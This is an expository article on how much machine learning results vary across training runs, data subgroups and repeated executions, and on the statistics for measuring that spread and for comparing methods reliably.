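# Variance across training runs and data subgroups as a measure of machine learning reliability

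## Training runs, subgroups and the ways to measure spread

Machine learning produces a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples. Developers usually grade a model by its accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on examples that were not used to fit it. Accuracy is an average, so it can stay the same even when the results behind it differ a lot. A model may do well on one group of people and badly on another, and a developer who repeats the fitting on the same data will get a somewhat different model. Researchers study what this spread shows about reliability, meaning whether a person can count on the system in a particular case.

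Suppose two models sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, and each is right 90% of the time over two hospitals of equal size. Model A is right on 90% of the X-rays at both hospitals, while Model B is right on 98% at the first and 82% at the second. At the second hospital, Model B is therefore wrong on 18 X-rays in 100 and Model A on only 10. The first hospital should prefer Model B and the second Model A, but neither can tell this from the average. If the developers retrain their model every six months, a hospital also needs to know how far the next version may differ from the one it tested.

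The same problem arises with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing code or managing a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. If the failures are predictable, a user can give those tasks to a person, but if they are random, she has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues take their standard from aviation and nuclear engineering, where high variance counts as a fault even if the average is acceptable.

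### What varies from one training run to the next

A training pipeline is the whole procedure for producing a model, including the data, network design, settings, software and hardware. A training run is one complete execution of the pipeline and produces one model. For a neural network, the run starts with random values for the weights (the network's adjustable numbers), processes the examples in small batches, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error.

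Training involves several sources of randomness. The initial weights are random, and so is the order of the data, since most pipelines reshuffle the examples on every pass. Many pipelines also use augmentation, which randomly crops or flips each image to add variety to a limited data set, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. All these random choices come from a random number generator, whose output is determined by a number called the random seed.

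The data sample also depends on chance, because collecting the data again would have produced different examples. Developers also run a hyperparameter search, trying out settings such as the size of each weight change, and repeating the search may lead to different values. In the strict sense, run-to-run spread is how much a metric differs between models whose training runs differ only in their random choices, so it excludes variation from the data sample and the hyperparameter search.

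The least visible source of variation is hardware arithmetic. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Graphics processors, which do most training, add numbers in parallel and in no guaranteed order, and fixing the seed does not control that order. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by training each of six image classifiers 16 times with the seeds free and 16 times with every seed fixed, under otherwise identical conditions. For WideResNet-28-10, the largest of the six, accuracy with fixed seeds still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 points when the seeds were free. Pham and colleagues also surveyed 901 practitioners, of whom 83.8% did not know of such variation or were unsure about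 it.

LeNet5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, gave different results. Without fixed seeds, 4 of its 16 runs ended below 20% accuracy, while the best reached 99.0%. With fixed seeds, the gap between the best and worst runs shrank to 1.2 percentage points. Part of that improvement may be luck, because all the fixed-seed runs started from the same initial weights, which happened to work.

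Developers can force the arithmetic to be deterministic, but the extra processor time this takes varies widely. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022) that deterministic training took 101% of the normal processor time for one popular network and 746% for another on an older chip.

Earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters most. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, cite one that found a larger effect from initial weights than from data order, and another that found the reverse. An experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, suggests that the ranking hardly matters. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten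 categories. For each source, they trained 100 models, varying that source and fixing the others. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for hardware arithmetic. When all the sources varied together, it was 0.26. If the four sources had contributed independently, their variances would have added up to a standard deviation of about 0.47.

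Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest disturbance that would have the same effect. They changed a single weight in the first layer by one bit, the smallest step the number format allows, and left everything else identical. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both accuracies were back near 90%, but the models had diverged. Over 100 runs, one-bit changes gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.21 points, about four fifths of the spread when all sources of variation were left free. Any two of the models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when all sources were free.

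So the randomness seems to trigger the spread, while its size comes mostly from the instability of training itself. Two further results are consistent with this. A one-bit change did not alter any of the predictions of a linear model, which has no intermediate layers, but adding one such layer was enough to introduce the instability. And when the runs stayed identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, the final spread was nearly as large as when they differed from the start. The effect was weaker on the easy task of reading handwritten digits, where one-bit changes produced only about half of the usual disagreement. *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* independently supports the general finding, reporting that rounding error alone can move test accuracy about as much as the ordinary randomness of training does.

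Developers gain little from controlling only some of the sources of randomness in training. Controlling all of them makes a result repeatable, which is useful for finding bugs, but it does not make the pipeline stable, because every run just repeats one of the results the pipeline could have produced.

### Five axes of variation

A model's score can vary with the training run and with the examples used to test it. Because a test set is finite, a different draw of the same size would have given a somewhat different score. This variation is called sampling noise. Performance also differs between subgroups, which are parts of the data defined by a shared attribute such as skin type, hospital or language.

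Researchers can also measure spread across conditions of use. The data a model meets in service may differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Conditions can also vary in smaller ways, and Rabanser and colleagues test agents with tool failures, reordered data fields and reworded instructions. Finally, researchers can measure spread across repeated executions of one trained model on the same task. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one execution and incorrectly on another.

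People often confuse training runs with repeated executions of a trained model, because both involve a seed. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret video and images, has a table of "seed variance" with standard deviations below 0.5 points. Those figures come from executing one trained model three times with its random choice of output switched off. They show that the scores are reproducible, but give no information about what a second training run would have produced. *VANTAGE-Bench* also warns against using them to compare models, since the choice of test items is the larger source of uncertainty.

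*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied the training seed by repeating the fine-tuning (further training) of a language model and changing only the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The usual error bar for its 1,000-item benchmark, which covers only sampling noise, was ±3.4 points. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), training seeds and execution seeds produced about equal variation. Repeated executions of fixed models on small sets of competition mathematics problems had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, and three training runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, though an estimate from three values is very rough. Still, the relative size of these sources of variation clearly differs from case to case, so a developer who has measured one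 cannot infer the others from it.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the variation in scores caused by the initial seed, the variation caused by data order, and the variation between successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) late in a single run. Training a large language model many times is usually impractical, so the paper measures the variation over the last few checkpoints of one run instead.

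Run-to-run variance can also differ between subgroups. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten models to recognise an attribute in photographs of celebrities. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was up to 3.3 times as large for older people as for the whole data set, although overall accuracy barely changed.

### The measures and their blind spots

Suppose two pipelines have each produced ten models. Pipeline P gave five models at 89% accuracy and five at 91%. Pipeline Q gave nine at 92% and one at 72%. Both average 90%, and the common measures of dispersion for each are as follows.

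| Measure | Pipeline P | Pipeline Q |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Range | 2 points | 20 points |
| Interquartile range | 2 points | 0 points |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst tenth | 89% | 72% |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. (For a sample, one divides by the number of runs minus one.) It counts results above and below the mean in the same way, and it suits results that cluster around a single value. LeNet5's 16 free-seed runs had a standard deviation of 38.7 points, but that figure doesn't show that most runs worked and four failed outright. The standard deviation also depends on how hard the test is. A right-or-wrong answer with probability p of being right has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*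 (2026) points out that a model that guesses on four-way multiple choice therefore has a lower variance than one that gets half the items right, regardless of how stable it really is.

The range is the best result minus the worst. It is easy to understand and shows when a run has gone very badly, but it uses only two runs and tends to grow with the number of runs. If results are normally distributed, the range averages about 2.3 standard deviations for five runs and 3.5 for sixteen, so ranges from different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

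The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. One extreme result cannot distort it, but this also means it can hide a failure. In the table, it makes the pipeline with the failed model look perfectly stable. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and results often fall into two clumps, one near the starting level and one near the final level. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, still prefer the interquartile range to the standard deviation in this field, and they pair it with a measure of the tail.

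That partner is conditional value at risk, which comes from finance. One chooses a fraction α, say a tenth, and takes the mean of the worst α of the cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\,]$$

where VaR_α is the value that marks off the lowest α of the distribution. It measures what a cautious user fears. It ignores everything above the cut-off, depends on the choice of α, and needs a lot of data: with ten runs, the worst tenth is one run. Chan and colleagues found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable by such measures. The pairing remains in use, for instance in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

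The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It allows the spread of quantities of different sizes to be compared, and Rabanser and colleagues use it for an agent's costs and running times. It can mislead when applied to accuracy. If the same models have a mean accuracy of 90% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the coefficient is 1.1% when calculated from accuracy but 10% when calculated from the error rate. It also becomes very large when the mean is close to zero.

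Subgroups need other measures because they are few and each has a name. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, 82% for Model B above. It does not show how many people belong to that subgroup or how accurate the model is on the others. The best-to-worst gap is the highest subgroup accuracy minus the lowest, 16 points for Model B. It does not show how accurate the model is overall, since a model with 60% accuracy on every subgroup has a gap of zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that sampling noise in small subgroups also exaggerates the gap.

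All these measures are based on scores, so they miss errors that move from one input to another without changing the total. The disagreement rate, also called churn, detects these changes by measuring the share of inputs on which two models give different predictions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 0% to 20% of inputs, since at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. Summers and Dinneen found a rate of 10.7%, about half of that maximum. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, their models' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.10 percentage points, but two models disagreed on 20.7% of the images.

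A high disagreement rate does not show which model is right, or whether either is. It also compares only final decisions. Banerjee and colleagues object that two models can assign the same labels even when their scores for how strongly they favour those labels are quite different. For agents, another measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all k repeated attempts.

### Putting the sources into one error bar

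A reported score usually mixes several of these axes, and a formula from the theory of educational testing takes them apart. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applies it to trained agents. Suppose a developer trains n_s models with different seeds, tests each on the same n_m items, and executes each model n_r times on every item. The variance of the mean score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{item}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r} \left[ + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_m} \right]$$

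The seed variance arises because some training runs produce better models than others, and the seed-by-item variance arises because different runs do well on different items. Noise is the variation between repeated executions of one model on one item. The item variance, in brackets, arises because some items are harder for every model. It counts only if the claim extends to new items, because on a fixed test set those items are equally hard for all the models and their difficulty cancels in any comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses a simpler version for a language model that is not retrained, and splits the total variance into a part due to the questions and a part due to randomness in the model's answers.

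To compare the terms, suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for seeds, 15 for seed-by-item, 20 for noise and 30 for items. These values are realistic because their squares sum to 1,526, the variance of a right-or-wrong score (counted as 0 or 100) for a model that is right about 81% of the time. With five seeds, 1,000 items and one execution each, the variance is 1/5 + 225/5,000 + 400/5,000 = 0.325, so the standard error, its square root, is 0.57 points. A claim about new items adds 900/1,000 to the variance, which raises the standard error to 1.11 points. The table compares this design with some alternatives.

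| Seeds | Items | Repeats | Standard error, these items | Standard error, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The seed term is only 1 point, against 30 for items, but it is the only one that a larger test set does not shrink. With a single seed, it makes up more than half of the variance on the fixed items. For new items, the number of items limits precision instead, and with 1,000 of them the standard error cannot fall below 0.95 however many models the developer trains.

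These standard errors apply to the average model that the pipeline produces. A customer who has bought one particular model can leave out the seed term. The standard error for that model's accuracy on new items is the square root of (225 + 400 + 900)/1,000, or 1.23 points. It does not apply to the next version of the model, and the formula has no term for a change in the conditions of use.

Real variance components can differ greatly from those in the example. Reveron-Fonseca trained two small agents, one with a memory and one without, to find an object on a grid, using 30 seeds each and 64 test maps as the items. For the agent without memory, the standard deviations were about 6 points for seeds, 14 for seed-by-map, 36 for noise and 30 for maps. Detecting a true difference of 5 points in final success between the two agents would take 43 seeds, and running each map three times instead of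 once would reduce that only to 36. When the outcome was a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, most of the variation was noise, so the same extra executions would halve the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference, from 93 to 46. Estimating the difference in final success to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for the fixed set of maps and 178 for maps in general. With only 64 maps, no number of seeds would be enough to estimate the memory-free agent's own success rate on maps in general that precisely.

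## The view that spread between runs is the error bar on every comparison

Most machine learning papers claim that a new method beats an older one, usually based on a table in which the new method scores higher. Run-to-run spread affects these scores as measurement error affects a laboratory result. If retraining the old method with another seed can raise its score by half a point, a new method's half-point lead may be due to the seed. In its strongest form, the view is that a claimed gain smaller than the run-to-run spread is no evidence that the new method is better.

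A claim about methods applies to every model that each method could have produced. Its error bar therefore has to include the seed term of the variance formula, which a larger test set does not reduce.

If a method's scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of σ, two single runs of that method differ by more than 2.8σ in one case out of twenty. A lead between single runs therefore has to be about that large before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With n runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), which shrinks as n grows, while σ stays the same. Chan and colleagues make this distinction when they decline to use confidence intervals as a measure of variability, because an interval shows how precisely an average is known, not how much the results vary. A researcher with 100 runs of each method can therefore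 establish a gain well below σ, so the spread between runs serves as the error bar only when comparing single runs or a handful of them.

"No evidence" is also slightly too strong. For someone who starts with no opinion about two methods, a lead of half a σ between single runs means a 64% chance that the leading method is better on average. That is weak evidence, and researchers who accepted it would be wrong about more than one claim in three.

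### From classifiers to reinforcement learning

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trace the concern to Thomas Dietterich, who studied statistical tests for comparing classifiers in 1998. He focused on variation from sampling the data. Most later work did the same and usually recommended paired tests, which compare two methods under matching conditions, such as the same data split, so that an unusually hard split counts against both. In 2005 Hothorn and colleagues proposed a framework that covered every source of variation, including the hyperparameter search.

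The problem became hard to ignore in deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one standard algorithm, TRPO, ten times to control a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test gave p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same source. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split shows that seed variation can look like a difference between algorithms, but not how often it does.

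Henderson and colleagues recommended many runs with different seeds, significance tests, and full reporting of settings and code, but declined to say how many runs were enough. By contrast, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best random seed.

Scores also vary between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size, and the average scores over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who compares a new method with the weakest of these can find a large, repeatable gain. Running more seeds would measure that gain more precisely but would not correct for the weak baseline.

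Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often comparisons based on a few seeds lead to false claims. In a demonstration on HalfCheetah, they ran the same code under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each, and Algo1 came out ahead with p = 0.031. They then took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them, and counted how often a test declared the groups different. A test with a 5% threshold should do so 5% of the time. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances, did so slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing results with replacement, so it works badly when there are very few of them, and it declared a difference about 10% of the time. Colas and colleagues recommended Welch's test, a threshold stricter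 than 5%, and at least 20 runs when using the bootstrap.

Chan and colleagues treated spread as a result to report alongside the average. To compare the spread of two algorithms, they use a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the runs between the algorithms to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. They also advise examining each task separately, because an algorithm can be steady on one and erratic on another. Later work has given their measures practical uses. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* points out that when runs vary little, a developer needs fewer of them to find a good agent. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranked algorithms for controlling a simulated epidemic, first by measures specific to that problem and then with the reliability measures added. The two rankings were very similar and had the same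 algorithm at the top.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran the largest experiment in this line of work, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark on which a program gets two to three hours of practice at each of 26 video games. Most published results on it rested on three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller sets from those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. Results were usually summarized by the median score across games, and estimating it precisely took 50 to 100 runs, although the folk wisdom in the field was that 20 or 30 would be enough. When they artificially raised one set of scores by 25%, detecting the improvement reliably from the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Their runs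 also suggested that one published ranking of two algorithms was the wrong way round.

They then examined other benchmarks, including Procgen, a set of 16 games, where they estimated the probability that a method claimed as an improvement would beat its predecessor on a randomly chosen game. The probability was only 50 to 70% for several claims, and no better than chance, at 40 to 50%, for one.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended intervals in place of single numbers, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of scores from all runs on all games. Unlike the earlier papers, theirs advised against significance tests, because a yes-or-no verdict leads readers to take "not significant" for "no difference". They also disagreed with Colas and colleagues about the bootstrap, which they found adequate with as few as ten runs. The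 two findings are compatible because Colas and colleagues resampled a few results on a single task, while Agarwal and colleagues pooled ten runs on each of 26 games, for a total of 260 scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default but warns that it needs more data, and tells researchers to switch to t-based intervals if the distribution of results allows it.

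### Five tasks and 200 seeds per source

Reinforcement learning is an extreme case, since the program's own actions determine what it learns from. Bouthillier and colleagues asked how far the concern applies to ordinary supervised learning, where the examples come with correct answers. They chose five tasks: classifying the photographs in CIFAR-10, outlining objects in photographs, judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting how strongly a protein fragment binds to a molecule of the immune system. The models ranged from a network with one hidden layer to BERT, a language model already trained on general text.

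For each source of variation, they trained 200 models, changing the seed for that source and holding the others fixed. To imitate collecting the data again, they sampled new training sets with replacement from the available examples and tested each model on examples left out of its training set. They also ran the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three common search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search.

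Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the data and the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as the initial weights. These smaller sources still matter, because half the variance is about 70% of the standard deviation. Summers and Dinneen found the sources of randomness inside training to be nearly interchangeable, but they did not resample the data. Researchers who repeat their training usually vary only the initial weights, so they miss the largest source of variance.

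Much of the effect of resampling comes from the limited size of the test set. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, sampling noise alone gives its score a standard deviation of 0.3 points on 10,000 test items and 1.9 points on 250. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this calculation agreed well with the variation they observed on the three classification tasks. Keller Jordan has since argued that much of the spread between seeds is sampling noise too.

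They also compared the total variance with the improvements between successive published records. The typical improvement was of the same order as the noise. Some were large enough to count as real progress and others were not. Small gains can still add up to a large one, even if no single paper proves that its own gain is real.

### Why varying more things gives a better estimate

It might seem that a careful researcher should hold as much as possible fixed, so that the comparison is clean. Bouthillier and colleagues show why this backfires. Suppose a researcher fixes the data split and the hyperparameters and trains k models that differ only in their initial weights. All k scores then share whatever luck that split and those hyperparameters brought, so they are correlated. If V is the variance of one score and ρ the average correlation between two of them, the variance of their mean is

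$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.2, 100 runs give a variance of 0.208V, about the same as five independent runs. Lowering ρ to 0.02 reduces the variance to 0.030V, equivalent to about 34 independent runs. Varying the data split, data order and augmentation along with the initial weights lowers the correlation without extra training.

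The ideal procedure would also repeat the hyperparameter search for every run. With 200 trials per search, 100 repetitions would take about 20,000 training runs. Searching once and reusing the settings would take about 300. In the experiments, the ideal procedure took 1,070 hours and the single-search procedure took 21, a 51-fold reduction. When only the initial weights changed, 100 runs of the single-search procedure were no more informative than two runs of the ideal one, even on the task where this worked best. When everything except the hyperparameter search changed, 100 runs took the same amount of computation but were as informative as between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task.

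Bouthillier and colleagues propose deciding whether method A is better than method B by estimating P(A > B), the probability that A beats B in one pair of runs. The researcher trains both methods on the same series of random splits, counts the share of pairs that A wins, and uses the bootstrap to put a 95% interval around that share. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, so a gain large enough to matter remains possible. They recommend 29 pairs of runs, which keeps both false claims and missed improvements to about 5% when the true probability is 0.75. With 29 pairs, A has to win at least 20, which gives an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.86.

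This rule is close to the blunt version of the view. If both methods have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, and the runs are independent, a P(A > B) of 0.75 corresponds to an average gain of 0.95σ, so gains smaller than about one standard deviation fall below the threshold. The number of paired runs needed also rises steeply as the gain shrinks, to about 180 for a probability of 0.6 and more than 700 for 0.55.

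In simulations based on the five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues compared their rule with two common habits. Comparing single runs led to false claims in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gain as large as those in published papers kept false claims below 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements. Their rule led to false claims in about 5% of cases and missed about 30% of real improvements. These results are somewhat optimistic, since the rule's threshold of 0.75 was chosen to suit the same five tasks. The condition on the upper end is also lenient, since a result passes as long as the data do not rule out a probability above 0.75. Still, the high miss rate for single runs means that researchers who do too few runs also discard methods that work.

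### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, asked how much a researcher could gain just by choosing the seed. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each. He also trained it for twice as long with 500 seeds, to check that the variation would remain once training had finished. Finally, he fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each.

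| Experiment | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 89.01–90.83% |
| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 90.14–91.41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.25–75.69% |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet50 | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 74.98–75.35% |
| ImageNet, self-supervised transformer | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 76.63–77.09% |

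The best and worst of the 10,000 seeds were 1.82 points apart, and Picard notes that computer vision researchers would widely consider a gain of that size significant. On ImageNet they would accept half a point, about the gap he found among only 50 seeds. He calls the extreme seeds "black swans", but even a small, normally distributed spread produces such extremes when this many seeds are tried. The best and worst of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution differ by 7.7 standard deviations on average, which here is 1.77 points.

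The danger therefore comes from selecting the best results. A researcher who reports one run chosen in advance will usually land within a few tenths of a point of the average. But researchers try many versions of a method and keep the best, and each version is also a new random draw. If someone tries ten changes that have no effect, the best will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.3 points in Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs. Picard adds that reviewers select again from more than 10,000 submissions a year to the major computer vision conferences. He concludes that many of the gains from recent methods are probably overstated, though not that the methods fail to work.

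Picard's study has limits, most of which he points out. His CIFAR-10 accuracy was at about the level of 2016, and better-trained models may vary less. But in a speed competition where the same kind of network reached 94%, one good entry still ranged from 93.7% to 94.5% over 50 runs. The ImageNet figures probably understate the variation, since every run started from the same pretrained weights and only the last layer was new. Picard recommends reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds.

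### How little a few runs tell

Researchers who repeat their training often stop at three or five runs, which is too few to measure the spread reliably, let alone to compare two methods. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five runs extends from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. If a paper reports a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five seeds, the interval for the true value is 0.12 to 0.57 points.

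The number of runs needed for a comparison follows from the size of the difference one wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that should find a true difference of δ with 80% probability, the number of runs per method is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. The table gives the same two calculations for other numbers of runs. The last column is calculated as if σ were known, so it is too optimistic in the first two rows.

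| Runs per method | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Smallest difference found with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 2.3σ |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.8σ |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 1.3σ |
| 16 | 0.74 to 1.55 | 1.0σ |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.7σ |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 0.4σ |

Uncertainty in σ can also lead researchers to plan too few runs. Colas and colleagues show that small samples underestimate the standard deviation on average, and that an estimate 40% too low is not unusual with five pilot runs. A researcher with that estimate would plan 7 runs for a comparison that needs 17. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

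One of their examples compared two variants of an algorithm that did seem to differ. With five seeds each, the second variant led by 1,382 points, but the t-test gave p = 0.1, and the chance of missing a true difference of that size was 51%. With ten seeds each, the lead was 1,633 points and p fell to 0.0037. Someone who had stopped at five seeds and reported "no significant difference" would probably have been wrong.

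### When more training data make a single run less reliable

All of these calculations treat σ as a fixed property of a method that a researcher could measure once and reuse. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, found that for some methods σ first rises as the training set grows, although one would expect it to shrink. They studied small networks that predict a number, such as the demand for rental bicycles, together with a margin of uncertainty. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score, an error measure for forecasts given as probability distributions. For each of nine training set sizes between 10 and 2,000 examples, they drew 50 training sets and trained a model on each.

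For two of the four methods in the main comparison, the spread between runs peaked at intermediate sizes on several real data sets. The simpler of the two trains one network to predict both a value and the margin of error for that prediction. On a robot-arm data set, its spread was largest at 500 training examples, where a single run typically differed from the 50-run average by 40% of that average, and only 14% of runs came within a tenth of it. On the bicycle data, the spread peaked at 100 examples, with a typical difference of 94% and only 5.9% of runs within a tenth of the average. A researcher who tested this method on a small sample, found it steady, and then collected more data could end up with a less trustworthy score.

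Zhan and colleagues also report that the variance at a given size predicts the error of a single run, with rank correlations above 0.96. This is unsurprising, because the typical relative error of one run is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Their experiment on the cause of the irregularity in the robot-arm data is more informative. Restarting the training several times or running it for longer removed only part of the irregularity. Nearly all of it disappeared when they changed the formula that the network minimises so that examples with a large predicted margin of error no longer lost their influence on training.

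The evidence for this finding is limited. The networks had only two intermediate layers, the other two methods mostly became steadier as data were added, and Zhan and colleagues found no such peaks when they repeated the experiment on classification tasks. Each run also used a new training set, so the figures combine the effects of the data sample and the seed. Still, they show that a standard deviation measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another, even for the same method on the same problem.

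### What papers report

For most of the past decade, papers have fallen well short of this advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that well-known reinforcement learning papers had commonly used five or fewer runs since Atari games became a benchmark. Picard wrote in 2021 that computer vision publications almost never combined results over several runs. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors whether they report error bars. Agarwal and colleagues saw such requirements as the most practical incentive for better reporting, since careful statistics tend to make a paper's claims less impressive.

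By 2026 the principle had become textbook material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", provides code for bootstrap intervals, and warns that conventional confidence levels mislead if a study compares many algorithms on many benchmarks without correcting for the number of comparisons. Practice has been slower to change. In the same year, Zhan and colleagues wrote that researchers routinely present a single average score as a stable property of a method.

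An error bar is also of little use unless the paper explains what it measures. "90.7 ± 0.2" over five seeds could give the standard deviation, the standard error or half the width of a 95% interval. The standard deviation is 0.45 if 0.2 is the standard error, but only 0.16 if 0.2 is half the width of a 95% interval. Readers also need to know what changed between runs. The "seed variance" in *VANTAGE-Bench* involved no retraining, yet it would satisfy a checklist that requires only error bars.

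Researchers who evaluate language models have mostly developed a different kind of error bar. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises developers to report a standard error with each score, calculated from the variation between test questions. This suits a customer choosing between finished models, a case that Bouthillier and colleagues exclude from their framework. But developers also use such scores to argue that a new training method works, and that argument needs to account for variation between training seeds, which this error bar omits.

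### The objection that repetition costs too much

The usual objection is that researchers cannot afford enough runs to measure the spread. Five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, according to Agarwal and colleagues, so 100 runs would take more than 50 years on a single GPU. If everyone had to do that many, only a few rich laboratories could work in the field.

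Many researchers could learn more from the runs they already do. Varying the data split along with the initial weights requires no extra runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers need far fewer runs to detect a given improvement with the interquartile mean than with the median, and they published every run from their experiments so that others would not have to repeat them. Zhan and colleagues suggest concentrating repetitions where the spread is largest instead of distributing them evenly.

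Pairing can save still more. When two methods face the same random conditions, the variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where ρ is now the correlation between the paired scores. If the two standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance and therefore the number of runs. How large ρ is depends on what the two methods share. A hard test split is hard for both, so sharing splits should help. Sharing a seed for the initial weights probably does much less, given that Summers and Dinneen could reproduce most of the run-to-run spread by changing one weight by a single bit. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise expect little benefit from it if the two methods use different network designs.

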